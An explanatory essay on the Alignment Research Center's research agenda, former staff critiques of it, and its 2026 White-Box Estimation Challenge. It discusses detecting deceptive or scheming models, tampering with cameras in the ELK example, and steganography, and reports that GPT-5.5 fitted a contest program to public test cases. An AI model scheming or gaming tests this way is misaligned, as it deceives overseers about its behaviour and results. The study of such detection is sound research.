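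The test measures agreement with experts, so it cannot show whether the experts were right. The experts often disagreed with each other, and their estimated agreement before the discussions and the filtering was only 53%. A reader of *TASTE* calculated that the researchers spent only about ten minutes on each proposal, and thought that neither they nor the models had enough time to form a considered opinion.

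Baig and colleagues thought that future models could close the gap. Sarah Wang's *GPT-6.2 Astra scores below chance on TASTE* (November 2026) describes a rerun in which two other newer models scored near chance. Nobody can check a judgement about which research will make AI safer the way a mathematician can check a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture by hand, so developers have much less to train a model on.

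## Mathematicians who worked at ARC and criticised its programme

For years ARC's staff did not write down many of the main questions in their programme, so outsiders had little to criticise. Two people who had worked there later published their doubts. Dmitry Vaintrob spent about three months at ARC on a work trial in the spring of 2024, and David Matolcsi was a theoretical researcher there from October 2023 to January 2025.

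Vaintrob came from pure mathematics. Wang (2010) reports in *Dmitry "Mitka" Vaintrob* that he did number theory research as a Harvard undergraduate and by 18 had won $150,000 in prizes for work on string topology, which studies loops in geometric spaces.

### An objection withdrawn

Vaintrob arrived at ARC somewhat sceptical but wanted to find the strongest version of its ideas. He left convinced that heuristic arguments rested on a confusion. ARC wanted one formal language for both logical proofs and statistical estimates, like the one for twin primes. Vaintrob thought the two just happened to appear in the same examples. He compared them to chemistry and information theory, which nobody considers a single subject even though chemists and information theorists are both interested in DNA.

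Vaintrob accused ARC of a motte-and-bailey fallacy, which means arguing for a bold claim and retreating to a modest one when challenged. The modest claim was that simple estimates often work. For instance, a quarter of whole numbers are divisible by 4 and a sixth by 6. If these properties were independent, one number in 24 would have both. The true figure is one in 12, because multiples of 4 and multiples of 6 are all even. Among even numbers, half are divisible by 4, a third by 6 and a sixth by both, so assuming independence gives the right answer once one accounts for evenness. Vaintrob agreed that mathematicians often guess well this way, but he saw no reason to expect a theory of such guesses that also included proofs.

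In 2025 he withdrew the objection after a conversation with Scott Aaronson. He had missed the connection with the no-coincidence principle, which he now explained with circuits. Suppose a circuit reads 20 bits, outputs five, and never outputs 00000. The chance that a random function would behave like this is

(31/32)^(2²⁰) ≈ e^−33,000,

so one would expect to find a reason. The reason might be statistical. If the last output bit depends on only three input bits, it has just eight cases to get right, and the chance that it is always 1 is 1/2⁸, or one in 256. But the reason might also be logical. The circuit might set the last bit to 1 unless it finds an exception, within some finite range, to the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers that was then unproved. Nobody could fully explain this circuit without knowing whether the hypothesis holds in that range. A complete account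 of why circuits avoid 00000 therefore needs both statistics and proofs, the combination Vaintrob had dismissed.

Vaintrob kept several of his other criticisms. Homomorphic encryption, which allows computation on encrypted data, makes it possible to build a program that does something surprising for a reason nobody can find without a secret key, so he expected heuristic arguments to be of little use against cryptographic forms of deception such as steganography. He had also sketched an argument to Matolcsi that, under some assumptions, any logic of heuristic arguments would be ordinary logic, perhaps with extra axioms. This no longer seemed fatal to him, because equations in whole numbers can encode logic too, and mathematicians still have useful methods for solving them.

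Vaintrob thought ARC's results were not yet exciting enough to show that the field was productive. He advised spending less time on universal questions about logic and cryptography and more on particular systems, though he believed ARC was already moving that way. He was also promoting his own research programme, which borrows methods from statistical physics to study such systems.

### The plan Matolcsi described

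Soon after joining ARC, Matolcsi volunteered to write about its plans for the public. He kept postponing this because he could never describe them in a way that sounded right to Christiano and Mark Xu. After he left, he published his understanding of the plans anyway. He did so in a personal capacity because by then he worked for the European AI Office.

*Obstacles in ARC's agenda* (Matolcsi, 2025) describes a plan in which an automated search looks for an explanation of a model's behaviour while developers train the model. A numerical score of the explanation's quality guides the search. ARC hoped that if these explanations could be used to estimate the probability of rare failures and detect anomalies well enough, this would solve eliciting latent knowledge (ELK) and deceptive alignment. The search had to cost only a modest fraction of what training cost, because otherwise developers would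 not pay for it.

Matolcsi gave the full plan roughly a 0% chance of working, while his colleagues usually said 10–20%. He admitted that with so much at stake, any higher estimate would have obliged him to return to ARC, which makes his reasons more informative than the estimate itself.

### What needs explaining

"Obama" usually follows "Barack" because of American politics, and studying a network can't reveal that reason. ARC would have to accept the pattern without explanation, as an "empirical regularity". But a model might also regularly behave well in tests whenever a prompt asks it to. Accepting that regularity without explanation would defeat the purpose of looking for explanations, because a model that was only pretending to behave well would show the same pattern.

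ARC hoped to design the score so that the search would concentrate on whatever mattered, rather than draw a strict boundary between the two. To show what could go wrong, Matolcsi described a model that has learned that apples fall and that the Moon orbits the Earth, but not that gravity explains both. If the score rewards deeper explanations, the search may use up its budget rediscovering Newton's theory, which the model never uses, before it reaches anything related to deception. If the score does not reward depth, the search may never examine the reasons for the model's good behaviour. Matolcsi knew of no score that avoided both problems.

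One commenter replied that ordinary training already handles a similar problem, since nobody tells a model which facts to memorise and which to derive. Matolcsi answered that training only has to find whatever predicts the data, whereas ARC's search would have to uncover scheming even when this did not improve the model's performance.

Matolcsi also thought that ARC's position on the Hadamard conjecture was an awkward foundation for an alignment programme. A Hadamard matrix is a square grid of 1s and −1s in which any two rows agree in exactly half their places, and the conjecture is that one exists for every size divisible by four. Mathematicians overwhelmingly expected this to be true, but ARC's researchers could not find a simple reason for it. This more or less committed them to believing that the conjecture was false or that everyone had overlooked the reason.

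### Failures too rare to sample

If developers can test a model on only 10,000 inputs and see no catastrophe, they cannot tell whether the risk is one in 100,000 or one in a trillion. ARC hoped to estimate such small risks by breaking a rare event into less rare parts and multiplying their probabilities.

Matolcsi's *Low Probability Estimation* describes a hypothetical model that goes wrong only when a prompt is extremely untrue, extremely unnecessary and extremely unkind. If each property appears in two of 10,000 test prompts, and the properties are independent, the chance of all three together is (2/10,000)³, or one in 125 billion. But if a tenth of the extremely untrue prompts were also extremely unnecessary, and a tenth of those were also extremely unkind, the chance would be one in 500,000. The true probability depends on how people write prompts, which nobody can work out from the model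 alone.

ARC usually answered that an estimate only has to take account of what the model "knows". Matolcsi tried for a year to understand what this meant. Partway through explaining it in his post, he stopped and admitted that he was "just regurgitating half-remembered words".

Developers might instead use the estimate as a training signal. An attacker would look for types of input on which the estimated risk was high, and developers would train the model until the estimate fell. Matolcsi objects using an old example of Christiano's, in which a model behaves well until it sees the prime factors of RSA-2048. Nobody knows those factors, so developers cannot put them into the test inputs. If they used random primes of the right size, they would include a correct one less than once in 10³⁰⁰ tries, so even a perfect estimate of the risk would be far too small for training to respond to. According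 to Matolcsi, ARC acknowledged this problem but had not solved it.

In ARC's first experiments, on small language models, a method that searched for inputs likely to produce the rare output did better than one that extrapolated from the model's internal numbers, which was closer to ARC's ideas. Matolcsi considered this a negative result, though not a conclusive one.

### The usual reason

ARC's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* returns to the example of the diamond in the vault. Developers would collect many cases in which the AI had protected the diamond and find an explanation for why the cameras showed it in place. If the cameras later showed the diamond for a different reason, the developers would treat this as a warning that someone had tampered with the cameras.

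Matolcsi's *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection* describes a thief who sends a swarm of microscopic robots to steal a diamond, and an AI that shoots them down with its own swarm. The diamond is safe, but for a reason that never came up in the earlier cases, so the alarm may go off. Matolcsi suspected that a new type of drill would be enough to cause a false alarm, while his colleagues thought it would take something stranger. They had no algorithm to test, so they could not find out who was right.

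ARC's proposed remedy relied on half-finished deceptions looking inconsistent. If an AI has tampered with two cameras, removing half of its actions may leave one camera showing the diamond and the other an empty pedestal. Removing half of an honest AI's actions might let the thief escape with the diamond, but the cameras would still agree. Matolcsi pointed out that this fails if the thief also tries to tamper with the cameras, a case ARC had no answer to. An honest AI would defend both cameras, but with half of its actions removed it might defend only one, and the cameras would then disagree just as if the AI had tampered with them itself.

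The method could also miss a real attack. A scheming model that behaves well to gain power may later attack for the same reason. If developers define "the usual reason" broadly enough to avoid false alarms, they may miss the attack.

### ARC's replies

ARC supported Matolcsi in writing his posts and recommended them on its website to readers who wanted to understand the objections to its plans. ARC was already aware of his main objection, since its *Can we efficiently explain model behaviors?* had identified finding explanations as the most likely main technical risk.

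In the comments, a researcher at ARC said the most troubling objections were false alarms, risk estimates too small to train on, and empirical regularities, but defended a more limited goal, a formal framework good enough to apply convincingly to neural networks. Matolcsi asked how this could have many uses if ARC had not dealt with empirical regularities. After discussing the question with others, the researcher could think of only one possible use, did not find it compelling, and told Matolcsi he was "basically right". The researcher still expected empirical regularities to be easier to deal with once ARC had a working notion of explanation, but now thought it worth doing some work on both in parallel.

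A much longer reply followed in 2026, apparently from Christiano, who had returned to run ARC. According to the reply, ARC had expected in 2025 to treat some logical facts as empirical regularities, such as the rule of thumb that a queen in chess is worth nine pawns. ARC now wanted to explain everything that follows from computation alone, and to use data only to learn facts about the outside world. For example, ARC should be able to work out from a chess network how much losing the queen reduces the network's chance of beating a particular opponent, more accurately than by playing a batch of games.

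That "Obama" follows "Barack" could still be a brute fact because it is simple, but "this model always behaves well" is about as complicated as the model itself and so could not be. This is a clearer answer than any Matolcsi reported hearing while he worked at ARC. But it requires ARC to explain all the structure a network has learned, and the reply's writer conceded that this made the agenda "look a lot more ambitious". In the discussion below *Returning to ARC*, ARC acknowledged that it could not yet do this even for the simplest networks. Matolcsi thanked the long reply's writer but said he no longer followed the work closely enough to respond.

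ARC's direction had changed in the meantime. In ARC's progress report for 2025, Eric Neyman wrote that its conceptual and theoretical progress was the fastest he had seen since 2022. In ARC's 2026 overview, Michael Winer attributed the change to a new principle that gave researchers a measurable goal for estimates computed from a network's weights. He noted that Matolcsi's posts came before most of this work, and he did not credit either critic with it. But he shared some of Matolcsi's doubts. He wrote that ARC had spent very little time on real-world data and that he could not "even begin to articulate" how anomaly detection would work.

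### Months inside and hours outside

Assuming a 40-hour week, Vaintrob worked at ARC for about 500 hours over three months, and Matolcsi for about 2,500 hours. By comparison, Daniel Dewey spent about 100 hours on MIRI's agenda for Open Philanthropy, and ARC thought a newcomer could produce a decent ELK proposal in about 30 hours. With the extra time, Matolcsi could learn about ARC's unpublished plans, and colleagues could tell him when he had misunderstood them.

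Working at ARC did not guarantee that either critic would understand its programme. Vaintrob missed an idea he called "quite basic", and grasped it only after talking to Aaronson, a complexity theorist outside ARC. He wasn't sure whether the conversation helped because they shared a mathematical language or because he did not expect someone he respected to hold silly views. Respect for Aaronson would be a poor reason to change his mind, but readers can judge the argument about circuits for themselves.

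Matolcsi was still confused about the plan after more than a year. This was stronger evidence that the plan itself was unclear than a reviewer's confusion after a few hours, which more reading might resolve. The 2026 reply partly supports this, since it conceded that ARC "didn't really have a clear view in 2025" of how its search would select what to explain.

Critics who worked at ARC are also a selected group. ARC chooses whom to admit, and people who find its ideas hopeless are unlikely to apply. Those who lose faith tend to leave, as Matolcsi did, so the estimates of 10–20% came mostly from people who had stayed. Both critics also liked and warmly praised their colleagues. Open Philanthropy's anonymous reviewers had fewer such ties to MIRI.

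Those reviewers also had finished proofs to check, so one of them could find the gap in Lemma 7. Vaintrob and Matolcsi mostly found missing definitions and algorithms, which ARC could always hope to supply later. ARC was then trying to explain small networks trained to find the second-largest number in a list. Matolcsi did say he would change his mind if ARC developed one method that could explain several networks doing different tasks of this kind. He would be "extremely impressed and surprised", and would have some hope that the method could extend to realistic cases.

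## The White-Box Estimation Challenge, 2026

In 2025 ARC adopted a goal that outsiders could test by computer. It wanted to estimate a neural network's behaviour from its weights more accurately than anyone could by running the network on random inputs with the same amount of compute. A year later it offered prizes to people who could do this better than its own researchers.

### Matching random sampling

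ARC's *Competing with sampling* starts from a simple version of ARC's safety plan, in which developers train a model until its estimated risk of catastrophe is low enough. A detector recognises catastrophic outputs, but if they are rare, estimating the risk by running the model on random inputs is very slow.

Suppose the detector raises the alarm only when three conditions hold together, and each has a one in a million chance. If we can tell from the network's structure that the conditions are independent, the chance of all three is one in 10¹⁸. Estimating this directly would take roughly 10¹⁸ samples, but estimating the three chances separately would take about 3 million. The saving depends entirely on independence, an assumption Matolcsi had questioned for real prompts.

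ARC calls its general claim the matching sampling principle. Given a short explanation of a network's structure and enough time to run the network *N* times, some estimator should achieve

squared error ≤ (variance of the network's output) / *N*,

which is what *N* random samples achieve on average. For example, a circuit with 100 input bits might output 1 on 49% of inputs, when a simple estimate predicts 50%. Sampling needs about 10,000 runs to notice the difference. But if the explanation points out that only the first ten bits matter, the estimator can check all 1,024 combinations and get the exact answer. ARC expects only to match sampling in the hardest cases, but it hopes that a method that always does so would do far better on trained networks, which have a lot of structure.

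The explanation could just contain the answer, so ARC requires the estimator to handle randomly chosen questions about the network. ARC also requires the estimator to be "mechanistic", which it has not formally defined but which roughly means that the estimator must deduce its answer from the network's structure. Suppose a crude argument gives 0 as a network's average output, but the network outputs 1 on each of 100 inputs tried. Someone who relied on sampling would conclude that the network nearly always outputs 1. A mechanistic estimator with no other information would answer 100/2^*n*, where *n* is the number of input bits, because it has no basis for extending the result to other inputs.

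### From one neuron to many layers

The simplest case is a single neuron that applies ReLU to a random number *X* from a standard bell curve, with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Half the time the neuron outputs zero, and otherwise it outputs *X*. Its mean output is exactly

1/√(2π) ≈ 0.399.

Sampling gives only an approximation. The output has a standard deviation of about 0.584, so the average of 10,000 samples has a standard error of 0.584/100, or about 0.006. Halving that error takes four times as many samples.

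The mean is harder to estimate in a second layer. Suppose a second-layer neuron receives the difference between the outputs of two such neurons, which are independent. This difference has mean 0 and a standard deviation of about 0.826. If it followed a bell curve, its mean after ReLU would be 0.399 × 0.826, or about 0.329. The true value is 0.282. The difference does not follow a bell curve because it is exactly zero a quarter of the time, when both neurons output zero. In a wide network, each neuron adds up hundreds of outputs, so the bell curve is a much better approximation.

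Cumulant propagation, which ARC introduced in 2022, corrects for what the bell curve leaves out. Cumulants are numbers that describe the shape of a distribution, starting with its mean, its variance and a measure of how lopsided it is. For a bell curve, every cumulant after the variance is zero. The method uses the first few cumulants of one layer to calculate those of the next, without running the network on any input. It also has to track how neurons vary together, because neurons in the same layer share their inputs.

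Estimation errors build up with depth because each layer passes on the errors of the layer before and adds its own. Tracking more cumulants helps, but the third cumulants of a layer with 1,024 neurons fill a table of more than a billion numbers, and the fourth would need more than a trillion. Sampling avoids this build-up of errors because it runs the actual network. Extra layers make each run take more computation but do not bias the average.

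ARC's 2026 result, summarised in *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs*, concerns untrained networks with random weights. (An MLP, or multilayer perceptron, is a simple network in which every neuron feeds every neuron in the next layer.) For a fixed depth and a large width *n*, ARC's method reaches a given accuracy about *n* times faster than sampling. In tests on networks with four hidden layers of 256 neurons, it sometimes needed less than a hundredth of the arithmetic that sampling did, though it often took longer to run because the code was unoptimised. It did even better on rare outputs, sometimes estimating a probability of 1/(100*N*) to within 30% with about as much arithmetic as *N* samples require. *N* samples are far too few to measure a probability that small. But the method worked less well as networks got deeper, and ARC thought outsiders could improve it.

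### A contest with a measured score

ARC ran the contest with AIcrowd, a company that hosts such competitions, and scheduled the warm-up round to open on May 28, 2026. Entrants write a program that receives the weights of a random network and predicts the average output of every neuron in the last layer. AIcrowd compares the predictions with averages over very many samples. It also counts the program's arithmetic operations, so faster hardware gives no advantage.

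The warm-up used networks 256 neurons wide and eight layers deep. Phase 1, which opened on June 18, increased the depth to 32 layers, according to AIcrowd's *Phase 1 of the White-Box Estimation Challenge is LIVE* (2026). Phase 2 used networks 1,024 neurons wide and 16 layers deep. In every round, the budget was enough to run the network about 65,000 times.

An entry's score was its squared error multiplied by the fraction of the budget it used, so lower was better. In Phase 2 the multiplier could not fall below a tenth, according to the entrant 504aldo in *Everything we tried*. Entrants who used plain sampling needed a better method to improve their score, because halving the number of samples would halve the multiplier but double the squared error.

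The prizes came to more than $150,000, with $50,000 for Phase 1 and $100,000 for Phase 2. Most of this was for the best scores, but ARC would also award $10,000 in Phase 1 and $20,000 in Phase 2, at its discretion, for the best algorithmic idea. ARC's *Algorithmic contribution prize guidelines* (2026) favour mechanistic methods over those that rely on sampling, finely tuned constants or indecipherable code written by language models.

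Entrants could use any method, but ARC wrote in *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge* that it "strongly" expected the best possible algorithms for the problem to avoid sampling entirely.

### Phase 1: better ways to sample

In Phase 1, the best methods instead "tended to be based on variations of sampling", according to AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live* (2026). No final ranking for either phase was found, although one entrant gave November 15 as the date for announcing the winners. The other evidence is provisional public scores and entrants' own accounts.

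*Variance reduction beats closure refinement* describes how a team started with an analytic estimator, which calculates its answer from the weights. This estimator did worse than plain sampling, and the team replaced it with a more careful sampler, which scored 23 times better.

A common trick is to run the network on each random input and on its negative. For the single neuron above, one of the two outputs is always zero and the other is the size of the input, so the average of each pair varies less than the average of two independent samples. Using 5,000 pairs instead of 10,000 independent samples reduces the standard error from about 0.006 to 0.004.

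Other entrants chose evenly spread inputs instead of random ones. The construction in skye_nygaard's *Kerdock/MUB Spherical Cubature for White-Box Activation Estimation* (2026) scored 4.2 times better than plain sampling. The complete version uses 129 sets of 256 perpendicular directions and their opposites, 66,048 inputs in total. One entrant proved that, for an idealised network of infinite width, no other fixed set of that size without negative weights could reduce a standard measure of error by more than about 0.02%. This result appears in *A Technique Census of Phase 1* (2026), a survey of the entries that jamesrahenry wrote with help from a language model.

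Some entries combined sampling with analytic calculation. The program in *A variance/bias budget for deep white-box mean estimation* (2026) samples through the first 31 layers and calculates the last. Team Puffi, according to *Phase 1 Write-Ups, Team Puffi*, submitted one entry to try the mechanistic approach and another to compete for the score. The mechanistic entry scored about 18 times worse, but the other entry also used an analytic estimate of the ninth layer to correct its samples, which cut its squared error by about 18%.

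By mid-August nobody had publicly explained the leading entry. Its squared error was about a fifth of the error with evenly spread inputs, and jamesrahenry suspected that its author had found a way to weight the inputs differently for each network.

In the discussion of *Bitter-lesson-pilled sampling-free propagator yielding 1.5e-5 raw MSE*, jamesrahenry also compared a simple analytic method with plain sampling on networks of different shapes. The numbers below are the analytic method's squared error divided by sampling's squared error with equal compute, so a value below 1 means the analytic method had the smaller error.

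| Layers | 64 neurons wide | 256 wide | 1,024 wide |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.11 | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| 8 | 0.49 | 0.11 | 0.03 |
| 16 | 0.64 | 0.37 | 0.12 |
| 32 | 3.24 | 1.04 | 0.34 |
| 48 | 2.42 | 1.07 | 0.78 |

At Phase 1's shape, 256 by 32, sampling and calculation were about equal. Entrants then found the sampling easier to improve.

### Phase 2: wider networks

AIcrowd said it had made the networks wider and shallower for Phase 2 to make methods like cumulant propagation more competitive. Based on the table, even the simple analytic method should have had about one-eighth the error of sampling at the new width and depth.

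504aldo did much better than that, scoring about 200 times better than plain sampling. ARC's own way of tracking third cumulants would have used 3.7 times the budget, so 504aldo stored them in compressed form. The program also approximated the part of the fourth cumulants that mattered by multiplying the covariances, which it already had, by a single number for each layer. This halved the remaining error with almost no extra computation.

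The entry ranked tenth of 139 on September 10. 504aldo did not expect to catch the leaders, who were more accurate with less compute, and so published the whole method online five weeks before the deadline, with a list of 25 ideas that had failed. One entrant tested the fourth-cumulant pattern in a different program and found that it held almost perfectly in the first layer but hardly at all in the last. 504aldo replied that the two of them had measured different quantities, but acknowledged mislabelling the quantity in the write-up and corrected the label. Another entrant changed one line of the code and improved the score by 3.5%.

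*Complementary Errors Beat Either Branch* (2026) describes an estimate that still uses one-quarter sampling, combined with three-quarters calculation, and has about 25% less error than its baseline. But the public evidence seems to support ARC's expectation much more strongly for Phase 2's networks than for Phase 1's.

That would have been stronger support if ARC and AIcrowd had fixed the networks' shape in advance. ARC's theorem already implied that calculation beats sampling when a network is wide enough for its depth, and after Phase 1 the organisers moved the contest towards such networks. The size of the improvement is still informative, because the theorem did not establish how well anyone could do at 16 layers. But no leaderboard could refute ARC's prediction, which was about the best *possible* algorithms. If sampling wins, ARC can reply that nobody has found the right calculation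 yet.

### From random networks to trained ones

ARC compares its plan to a proof by induction. Every network starts with random weights, so the base case is to estimate the behaviour of random networks, which is all the contest tests. The inductive step is to update the estimator each time training changes the weights.

ARC expects the other step to be much harder. Its method works because the signals in a wide random network are close to bell curves and the small deviations are predictable. Training can make particular, complicated deviations important. ARC suspects that the estimator could use the advice it hopes to gather during training to identify which ones to track. An entrant could win the contest without helping to solve this problem. Some entrants tuned their programs to random networks. 504aldo's estimator includes 16 numbers fitted to eight of the public examples, and there is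 no reason to expect them to suit a trained network.

Contestants also estimate averages, while the safety plan requires estimates of rare events. ARC tested its own method on both, but a program that predicts a neuron's average output very accurately might still be useless for estimating the probability of a one-in-a-billion failure.

A perfect estimator could calculate how often the detector would raise the alarm, but the plan could still fail, because a model more capable than the detector might cause a catastrophe that the detector does not recognise. ARC treats this as a separate problem. People can therefore settle whether a program beats sampling on these networks without agreeing on whether it will ever make AI safer, and entrants did not have to share ARC's views to take part.

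### Language models as contestants

Progress on some of ARC's central problems had come to depend on improving a measurable score. ARC held the contest partly to find out how much of that work language models could do, and it encouraged entrants to use them.

Many entrants used AI to develop their programs. Claude wrote every line of 504aldo's program, while 504aldo chose the directions and ran the experiments. *Stabilizing cumulant propagation at depth 32* describes a similar arrangement, in which Claude proposed experiments, wrote the code and drafted the documents. Pepper (2026) listed Claude Opus 5 as a co-author of *Sampling-Free Estimation of Deep ReLU Activations*. The central component of that design was the subject of about 90 experiments before it turned out that deleting it barely changed the predictions and cut the computation by 61%.

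Four teams separately built the full set of 66,048 inputs. Such agreement would normally be good evidence for an idea, but one entrant, who had used billions of tokens of model output, wondered whether people were converging on the same methods because they were all asking similar models.

Programs could also use shortcuts to improve their scores. ARC had warned that a program could cheat by tampering with the count of its operations. One entrant reported that GPT-5.5 had fitted a program to the public test cases, which a second model detected during an audit. Another disclosed an error in the operation count that roughly doubled the number of samples a program could use. When AIcrowd rescored Phase 1, two entries with implausibly low errors disappeared from the leaderboard. In Phase 2, AIcrowd banned any computation that its counter could not measure. It planned to decide the prizes by running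 the final programs on new networks, which should expose any that had merely memorised the public ones.

ARC does not appear to have assessed yet what the entrants' models contributed. But it drew a lesson about AI from a related project, which Hilton, Brownlie and colleagues (2026) describe in *On cumulative squared error for mechanistic estimators*. They tried to replace the vague word "mechanistic" with an exact criterion. The squared error of sampling shrinks in proportion to 1/*N*, where *N* is the number of samples, so its total over all *N* is infinite. They conjectured that there is always a mechanistic estimator with a finite total, which requires it to beat sampling by only a small margin. If so, an AI system could search for estimators with a finite total without anyone having to judge whether they were mechanistic.

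They proved this for several kinds of problem. After about six months, just as they were about to release their paper, an internal OpenAI model found a counterexample to a version of the conjecture. They checked the counterexample with the proof checker Lean and concluded that the main conjecture was very likely false too. The test had another weakness, which Phase 1 had also exposed. Evenly spread inputs often beat random sampling in the same way, although nobody would call that method mechanistic.

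Hilton and colleagues considered this only a small setback for the matching sampling principle, which the counterexample does not refute. But they called it "a strategic mistake" to have spent about a person-year on a formal problem that AI would predictably have had a good chance of solving soon. ARC has since put more of its time into conceptual work, writing and infrastructure, so that it can hand technical problems to more capable systems when they arrive.
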